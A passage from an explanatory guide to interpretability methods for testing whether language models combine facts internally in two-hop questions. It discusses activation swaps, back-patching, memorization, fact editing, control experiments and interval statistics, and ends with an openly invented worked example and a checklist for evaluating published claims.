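| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

All five swaps produced the predicted capital, which would be very unlikely if they had only caused random damage. The features for places that are not US states had to be much stronger to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less well with a question about a state.

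The same analysis found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The prompt still contained "Dallas" during the swap, so the swap overcame whatever support this shortcut gave to Austin. But Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to minus two times their normal value, which could have pushed the model away from Austin more strongly than removing them would. The swap shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

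A successful swap doesn't prove that the model needed the intermediate entity to answer the original question. Suppose the route through Texas adds 5 points to Austin's score, the shortcut adds 3, and every other city has a score of zero. After a perfect swap from Texas to California, Sacramento has 5 points and Austin keeps the 3 from the shortcut. If these are the only two serious candidates, Sacramento's probability is about 88%. The swap changes the answer, even though the shortcut alone would have made Austin the top answer to the original question.

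To estimate the shortcut's contribution, a researcher could patch the Texas representation into the Oakland question and compare the result with the ordinary Dallas question. Both then have Texas as the bridge, but only the second mentions Dallas. If Austin is equally probable in both, the name adds little. If Austin is much less probable in the patched Oakland question, the shortcut probably matters, provided the patch transferred Texas completely.

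### Moving hidden states to earlier layers

Biran and colleagues intervened in open models to learn where two-hop answers form and why they are sometimes wrong. Their questions describe the bridge with a phrase that ends in the head entity's name, such as "the performer of Imagine", so they looked for the bridge at the end of that name.

To test whether information moved from the earlier position to the end of the question, the researchers blocked the end position from reading the earlier one, over seven layers at a time. They also used two methods of reading hidden states. At least one of the three methods detected the transfer in 78–97% of the questions that the models had answered correctly.

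These figures are weaker evidence of two-hop inference than they may seem. Only the blocking experiment shows that the answer depends on the transfer. But the blocking also keeps information about the name "Imagine" itself from reaching the last word, so a model that directly associates the song with Yoko Ono might also fail to give the answer. Replacing the intermediate entity, John Lennon, with another singer and checking whether the answer changes to that singer's spouse would better separate the two explanations.

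Their other intervention, which they call back-patching, is the one described near the start, in which a hidden state from a later layer goes back into an earlier one. They tried it at two positions in questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts, and counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer:

| Model | Failed questions | Repaired at the end of the head's name | Repaired at the end of the question |
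|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues take these repairs as strong evidence that the bridge often forms too late for the second lookup. The timing data are less consistent. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones. It also became readable later for wrong answers in three other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two.

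Trying every pair also gives the model many chances to produce the right answer by luck. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the second layer is earlier than the first, and LLaMA 3 70B, with 80 layers, has 3,160. A useful comparison would be to choose one plausible wrong answer for each question in advance and count how often at least one pair produces it.

For 33–65% of the failed questions, depending on the model, the right answer was already readable at the end of the question. Putting the state from that position back into an earlier layer may repair some failures by strengthening an answer the model has already found, whether by inference or by recall. Repairs at the end of the head's name are better evidence of a late bridge, although they too could help the model recall a stored answer.

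### Swapping in the same bridge from another question

Usually the researcher replaces the bridge with a different one and expects a new answer. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced it with the same bridge from another context and checked that the answer stayed the same. Suppose a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, Virgin's sister is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. When the model is asked where Russ's spouse was born, a researcher can replace the model's hidden state for "Russ's spouse" with the one for "Virgin's sister". If both represent Hay the same way, the answer should still be Showing.

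The researchers did this in their eight-layer model, at the layer where the bridge had formed. They included two checks:

- They replaced the bridge's hidden state with random noise. Accuracy fell, so the model was not ignoring that position.
- They replaced the hidden state at the second relation ("birthplace" in the example) with one from a question that had a different answer. This prevented the model from using an answer already present at that position, so a correct answer had to come from the substituted bridge.

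Early in training, the same-bridge swap usually failed. The model could already answer its training questions, but its representation of Hay depended on which fact had led to it. Later, swaps began to succeed when the substitute came from a fact the model had practised combining with others, and accuracy on new combinations of practised facts rose at about the same time. Swaps from unpractised facts began to succeed later still, as accuracy rose on questions that used such facts as the first hop.

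This fits the view that the model learned to form one reusable representation of each bridge. The timing alone doesn't prove that this representation caused the improvement, but the swaps show that the upper layers could use it to produce the right answer.

A similar swap could test larger models. In the Olympics question, the researcher could replace the state for Johansson's birth year with one from another person born in 1984. If the model infers the answer from the year, it should still output "United States". If the answer depends on something specific to Johansson in that state, the output may change. The other person should not be American, because that nationality could itself lead to "United States".

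### Why an unpractised second hop fails

Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail on second hops they haven't practised because their upper layers never learned to look up those facts from a bridge entity. Three experiments support this.

The first experiment blocked the last position in the question from reading the position that represents the entity it needs. Doing this in the top three layers made little difference for single-fact questions, because the answer had already formed in lower layers. For two-hop questions, it reduced accuracy almost to zero, because the second lookup happens in the top three layers.

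They then trained only the top three layers to look up the unpractised facts, with hidden states as input instead of ordinary symbols. This training included no two-hop examples that used those facts, but it substantially improved the model's answers to two-hop questions that did.

Finally, they trained a looped version of the model, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so a fact stored once was available at both depths. When the second fact was unpractised, the looped model scored 97% if the first fact was practised and 84% if it wasn't. The ordinary model scored close to zero in both cases. On natural-language questions made from Wikidata, a looped model of the same design scored 79% and 66% respectively.

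The hidden states suggest why looping helped. In the ordinary model, the state for a bridge had a cosine similarity of about 0 to the model's first-layer state when it read the same entity as input (1 means the two point in the same direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. This supports the suggestion by Balesni and colleagues that a bridge may be in the wrong form for a second lookup.

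### Memorized answers can depend on the bridge too

The simplest prediction is that a memorized answer will stay the same when the researcher removes the bridge entity. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reason to Rote* with wrong answers, which a model could only have memorized.

Researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented people and questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the right answer is Helen. They replaced the right answer with a random name in 5% of the 6,400 training questions. By the end of training, the model reproduced almost all of these wrong answers and answered new questions correctly.

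Earlier in training, the model often gave the right answer to the altered questions, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It later switched to the wrong answers but still worked out the right ones. A simple classifier could recover the right answer from a middle layer in more than 30% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

To remove the bridge, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify it from the hidden states, deleted the information the classifier relied on, and repeated the process until the classifier's accuracy fell below 10%. As controls, they deleted either a random direction or the average of the bridge representations from the hidden states.

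Removing the bridge substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong answers, especially at layer 2, and lowered that of correctly inferred answers even more. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on Drew, although the model could in principle have linked the question directly to the stored name.

Du and colleagues think the model stores the exceptions by building on its existing method of inference, with clues spread over the question and the intermediate result. Other experiments support this. The connections that mattered for inferred answers were largely a subset of those that mattered for memorized ones. Disabling important attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, also harmed memorized answers less than inferred ones.

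However, a memorized answer does not always depend on the bridge. Zhang and colleagues' model memorized answers before the bridge had clearly formed. Du and colleagues' model learned to infer first and memorized the exceptions afterwards, so the bridge was already available for memorization to use. A large language model could have learned a composed fact in either order. It also has less need to learn a true composed fact as an exception, since inference gives the same answer.

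These results change how researchers should interpret each outcome of the Olympics experiment:

| Result | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| "United States" survives every effective replacement of the year | The model doesn't need the year | A backup copy of the year is still in use |
| "United States" becomes less likely, but no particular country replaces it | The hidden state matters | The model uses the year as a cue for a memorized answer |
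| The answer follows each new year to its host | The model can look up the host from the year | It also has a memorized answer that the swap disrupted |

The last row needs care because, if the swap disrupts a memorized answer, the model may fall back on inference and name the host for the new year. Du and colleagues did not try replacing one bridge with another, but their model was still computing the right answers beneath the memorized ones, so this could well happen. A change from "United States" to "South Korea" is good evidence that the model can combine the facts internally, but weaker evidence that the original answer came only from combining them.

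Researchers can estimate how much this matters by reusing the control suggested for reading methods, in which the training text states the composed fact for only some of the invented people. They would run the same swap on both groups. If the answers change equally often in each, researchers can't use the swap to tell which answers the model originally memorized.

### Editing one fact

Researchers can run a similar test by changing one atomic fact in the model's weights, for example by training the model further on the false statement that Johansson was born in 1988. An inferred answer should then change, in this case to "South Korea", while a separately stored answer should not.

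Writing the false birth year in the prompt is not an equivalent test, because the model can then read 1988 directly and only has to look up who hosted the Games that year.

MQuAKE, the set of two- to four-hop questions that Liu and colleagues used, is also useful for testing edits. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) shows why an edit's failure to produce the new answer is poor evidence of recall. After an edit changed a person's country of citizenship to Japan, a model asked for the head of state of that person's country might answer "Japan". With two of the editing methods, 25–56% of the errors on a set of difficult two-hop questions were of this kind. A model reciting its old answer would instead name the head of state of the person's original country.

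The researchers then replaced only the bridge's hidden state in the edited model with the state that the original model produced when it read the new country's name. On 213 two-hop questions, this raised the accuracy of edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28% to 54–55%. The same replacement gave accuracies of 35–45% for Llama 3 and 45–51% for Qwen3. When they inserted the state for the old country or an unrelated entity instead, accuracy was at most 20%.

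The model could still do the second lookup once it had the right input, so many of the failures came from a poor representation of the bridge entity. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" as an answer, but not always to represent Japan in a form that the next step could use. A researcher who treated every failed edit as a sign of a memorized answer would have greatly overestimated how much the model memorizes.

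An edit can also fail because it changes the wrong layers. Feng and colleagues found that a model could use a new fact as the first hop only when the fact was stored in the lower layers. Before concluding that the Olympics answer is memorized, a researcher should check that the edit works in other questions that start from Johansson's birth year, such as who won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature.

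An edit can also change too much. After changing Johansson's birth year, the researcher should ask the model the Olympics question about other people born in 1984. The answer for them should still be "United States". If it has become "South Korea", the training may have linked the wording of the question to South Korea, or changed the model's stored facts about the 1984 Games.

A second test is to edit the other fact so that the model gives Canada as the host of the 1984 Games. If the model infers its answers, they should change to "Canada" for everyone born that year. If the answer changes for most people but stays "United States" for Johansson, the model may have a separate association for her.

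### Controls for a swap

A good experiment includes swaps that should leave the answer alone or fail to produce the predicted one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, who replaced hidden states at written reasoning steps, sorted the results into predicted new answers, other changes and unchanged answers. They also took entities from unrelated problems, and applied some patches after the model had already written its answer, when they could no longer affect it. The same approach works for latent inference:

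| Replacement at "born" | Expected result if the model uses the year |
|---|---|
| 1988, taken from several different phrases | South Korea |
| 1984, taken from a person who is not American | United States |
| A state from an unrelated question, such as one about a painting | No particular increase for South Korea |
| Random noise of similar size | "United States" less likely, with no particular increase for South Korea |
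| 1988, inserted after later words have read the year | United States |

As with reading methods, the researcher should choose the layer and the strength of the replacement using one set of questions and report results on another.

The strength of an intervention matters because intervening can create hidden states that the model would never produce by itself. Random noise does this, and features at eight times their normal strength may too. The model's reaction to such a state may reveal little about how it normally answers. A state copied from another real question is more natural, but it can still conflict with the surrounding text, for example when the rest of the model still represents Johansson. A predicted answer that appears at normal strength is more convincing than one that appears only after heavy amplification.

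Backup routes cause the opposite problem, because a model that uses the bridge may still keep its answer when the bridge is changed. In Du and colleagues' model, two attention heads read the same relation, and the researchers had to disable both to fully break the inference. The bridge itself can also appear in more than one place. Biran and colleagues found it at the end of the question in 34–75% of correctly answered cases, as well as at the end of the head entity's name. In the Olympics question, the model could retrieve 1984 again at a later word by attending to Johansson's name. To rule this out, a researcher can replace the year at several positions together or block attention from later words to the name.

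The choice of questions also limits what a swap can establish. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and selected their published examples from those successes. Their five swaps all start from the Dallas prompt. These swaps are strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate place to find a capital, but they don't show how often it does. To estimate that, a researcher would need to choose a few hundred questions before looking inside the model, run the same swap on each, and count the questions where the method found no intermediate entity to replace.

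## A worked example from question list to verdict

The experiment and numbers in this section are invented. A researcher has an open model with public training data and writes 1,000 two-hop questions. One is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year the composer Ryan Cayabyab was born?" The bridge is 1954 and the answer is Linus Pauling. The researcher chooses the filters, the scoring rule and the layer for the later swaps before seeing any two-hop results.

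The model knows both facts for 700 of the questions. Without written reasoning, it answers 350 of those correctly, or 50%. The researcher can now report a compositionality gap of 50%, but can't yet tell how the model reached its correct answers, because it could have recalled all 350.

### From 50% to 20%

Three filters follow:

| Stage | Questions left | Correct answers left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
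| Model knows both facts | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| Drop questions whose head and answer co-occur in training | 280 | 96 | 34% |
| Drop correct answers that survive deletion of part of the question | 240 | 56 | 23% |
| Drop correct answers that name the bridge | 230 | 46 | 20% |

The co-occurrence search removes 420 questions, of which the model had answered 254 correctly (60%). At its success rate on the remaining 280, it would have answered only 144 correctly, 110 fewer. Memorized answers may account for many of those 110. But the removed questions may also be easier because they tend to be about more famous people, so the researcher can't report that the model memorized 110 answers. The researcher can say only that the model correctly answers about a third of the questions for which the search found no document that could state the composed fact, and some of those answers may be guesses.

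The search removed 166 wrong answers along with the 254 correct ones. The last two filters removed 50 correct answers and no wrong ones, so they could only lower the score. If all 50 came from latent inference, the score should be 96 of 280, or 34%. If none did, and the researcher counted them as failures instead of dropping them, the score would be 46 of 280, or 16%. The paper should give both figures next to the 20%.

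After applying all three filters, the researcher can say that the model directly answers a fifth of the remaining questions, and that the filters detected no shortcut behind those answers.

### The interval and the guessing baseline

A different set of 230 questions would have given a slightly different score. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a formula for the Wilson interval, which is more reliable on small tests than the usual normal approximation. With p as the share correct, N as the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

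[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] ÷ (1 + z²/N)

For p = 0.20 and N = 230, this is (0.208 ± 0.052) ÷ 1.017, or about 15% to 26%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, after comparing methods on simulated and real evaluation data. The normal approximation would give nearly the same result here, but it is unreliable for very low scores. For 1 success in 46, it runs from −2% to 6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 11%.

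The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a dozen of them have 1954 as the bridge, one well-learned fact about Pauling could produce several of the 46 successes, and the real uncertainty would be larger. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty about the 50 dropped answers, which alone could put the success rate anywhere from 16% to 34%.

To estimate the score from guessing, the researcher next grades each of the model's 230 answers against the correct answer to another randomly chosen question of the same type, and repeats this many times. On average 3% match, or about 7 of 230. Drawing answers from other types would make this baseline too low, because a chemist's name can never match a golfer's. Balesni and colleagues made a similar comparison using loss instead of accuracy.

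The whole interval lies far above 3%, so the model isn't just naming popular laureates. If it gets a share x of the questions right by a better method and guesses on the rest, with 3% of its guesses correct, then x + 0.03(1 − x) = 0.20. This gives x = 17.5%, or about 40 questions. The model's answers therefore depend on something specific to each question, which could be the year or a direct link, such as one between Cayabyab and Pauling, that formed as a side effect of training.

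A tester can also check the baseline on a weak model. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning*, the older Claude Haiku 3.5 scored very low on the two-hop questions. Since it is presumably a decent guesser, its low score suggests that the limit on common answers worked.

### Written reasoning

With written reasoning, the model answers 216 of the 230 questions correctly (94%). These include at least 170 (216 − 46) of the 184 questions it got wrong when answering directly, so confusing wording and wrong reference answers can explain few of those failures. Since the model also passed the single-fact checks without written reasoning, the researcher can conclude that it usually fails to combine the facts internally. This comparison doesn't show how the model produced its 46 correct direct answers.

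### The swap

For each of the 46 successes, the researcher replaces the hidden state for the bridge with one from a question with a different bridge. In the Cayabyab question, a state for 1921 should change the answer to Frederick Soddy, who won the chemistry prize for that year. The model gives the predicted new answer in 30 of the 46 cases (65%, with an interval of 51% to 77%).

As a control, the researcher repeats each swap with a hidden state from an unrelated question and counts how often the model gives the answer predicted for the original swap, such as Soddy. This happens once in 46 cases, so damage to the hidden state can't explain the 30 successful swaps.

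The researcher can now conclude that the model is capable of latent inference on questions like these, with good evidence of it on 30 of the 230 (13%). A direct link may still have helped with some of those 30.

### The 16 undecided answers

Suppose the model kept its original answer in 9 of the other 16 cases and gave some third answer in 7. It would be a mistake to report these as 16 recalled answers, because a swap can fail even if the model inferred the original answer:

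- The researcher changed the year at one position, but the model had already passed it on to later words or kept a second copy.
- The donor state didn't represent 1921 clearly enough.
- The model doesn't know who won the prize in 1921. The fact check covered the original chain, and the new one needs its own check.
- The model knows the 1921 winner but can't look it up from an internal bridge. This is a serious possibility for a model that fails 80% of two-hop questions, so it is best to use replacement bridges from questions it answers correctly.

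In real models, a swap can often have only a partial effect. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions followed by filler tokens. One task asked for the sum of a remembered fact and a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. For 500 pairs of questions, the researchers took what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question and inserted it into the other. The donor question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer only 13% of the time. In a task with systems of equations, the insertion changed the answer in 35% of cases and produced the donor's answer in 6%. The stored content clearly affected the answers, but counting only the cases where the model gave the donor's answer would have missed most of the effect.

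Failing to read the bridge in the 16 cases wouldn't settle whether the model recalled the answers or inferred them, either. Biran and colleagues could read it at the end of the head's name in only 46–75% of the questions their models answered correctly.

The researcher can investigate the 16 further by recording how far Soddy rises in the ranking after each swap, and by replacing the year at several positions at once. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more precise swap, which exchanges only the parts of a hidden state associated with two chosen words. Its basic form works only for single-token words, so it can't handle years that a model splits into digits.

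### Changing one number

Suppose instead that the model answers only 69 of the 230 questions (30%) correctly when it reasons in writing. The swaps still show that it can infer some answers, but its 20% direct success rate no longer measures how well it combines facts. Unclear questions, wrong reference answers or a broken prompt could cause most of the failures. If all 46 direct successes are among the 69 questions it can answer in writing, its direct success rate on those is 67%. The researcher should read the written steps and repair the test before reporting any rate.

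**The predicted answer appears in 2 of 46 swaps.** This barely differs from the mismatched donor's 1 in 46, so the swaps give no evidence of latent inference. The model still beats guessing on questions that passed the search, but how it does so is unknown. The researcher can check whether the swap method works at all by naming the year in the question ("In 1954, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded to") and replacing the hidden state at the year. If that reliably changes which winner the model names, and swaps at several layers and positions in the two-hop questions still fail, a shortcut becomes the most likely explanation.

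Something close to this happened in a small experiment described in a forum post, *Small Models Have a Global Workspace*. Its author gave five small models 90 two-hop questions each and swapped the bridge in the ones they answered correctly:

| Model | Bridge readable | Predicted answer came first | Predicted answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two sizes combined | 13 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
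| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

GPT-2 may have recalled or guessed its 22 correct answers, since the bridge was often readable but swapping it never produced the predicted answer. But the tool used for the swaps also found no more structure in GPT-2's hidden states than expected by chance, so it may not work on GPT-2. With only 22 attempts, the true success rate of the swaps could also be as high as 15%.

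If the guessing baseline is 18%, it falls within the interval of 15% to 26%. Answers unrelated to the questions would then produce 46 or more matches about a quarter of the time, so the score is no longer evidence that the model does more than guess. Allen-Zhu's birth-year questions have the same weakness because they have only three possible answers.

The swap results would still suggest that the model can use the bridge, but the researcher couldn't say how often it does. The combination would also be suspicious, because if a few popular answers produce a baseline of 18%, they should turn up by accident in more than 1 of 46 mismatched swaps. The researcher should check both calculations before drawing a conclusion.

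### Checklist for a published claim

- **Counts:** Look for the number of questions, and of correct answers, before and after each filter. If a filter dropped only correct answers, put them back and recalculate the score.
- **Fact check:** Make sure that the model had to state the single facts under the same conditions as the two-hop answers, with written reasoning off in both.
- **Search:** Find out whether the authors searched the model's own training data or a substitute, and which names they searched for.
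- **Guessing:** Compare the score with what a model would get by giving common answers of the right type.
- **Uncertainty:** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that question-and-answer tests rarely come with error bars. If the paper gives the counts, you can calculate a Wilson interval yourself.
- **Written reasoning:** Check that the model can answer the same questions in writing. If it can't, its direct failures say little about latent inference.
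- **Swap:** Look for a predicted new answer, a mismatched donor, and questions chosen before anyone looked inside the model. Count failed swaps as undecided.
- **Wording:** A few well-controlled swaps can support "the model can infer answers". "The model usually infers answers" needs a rate over a stated set of questions, and "the model cannot" needs evidence that the test would have detected an inference.
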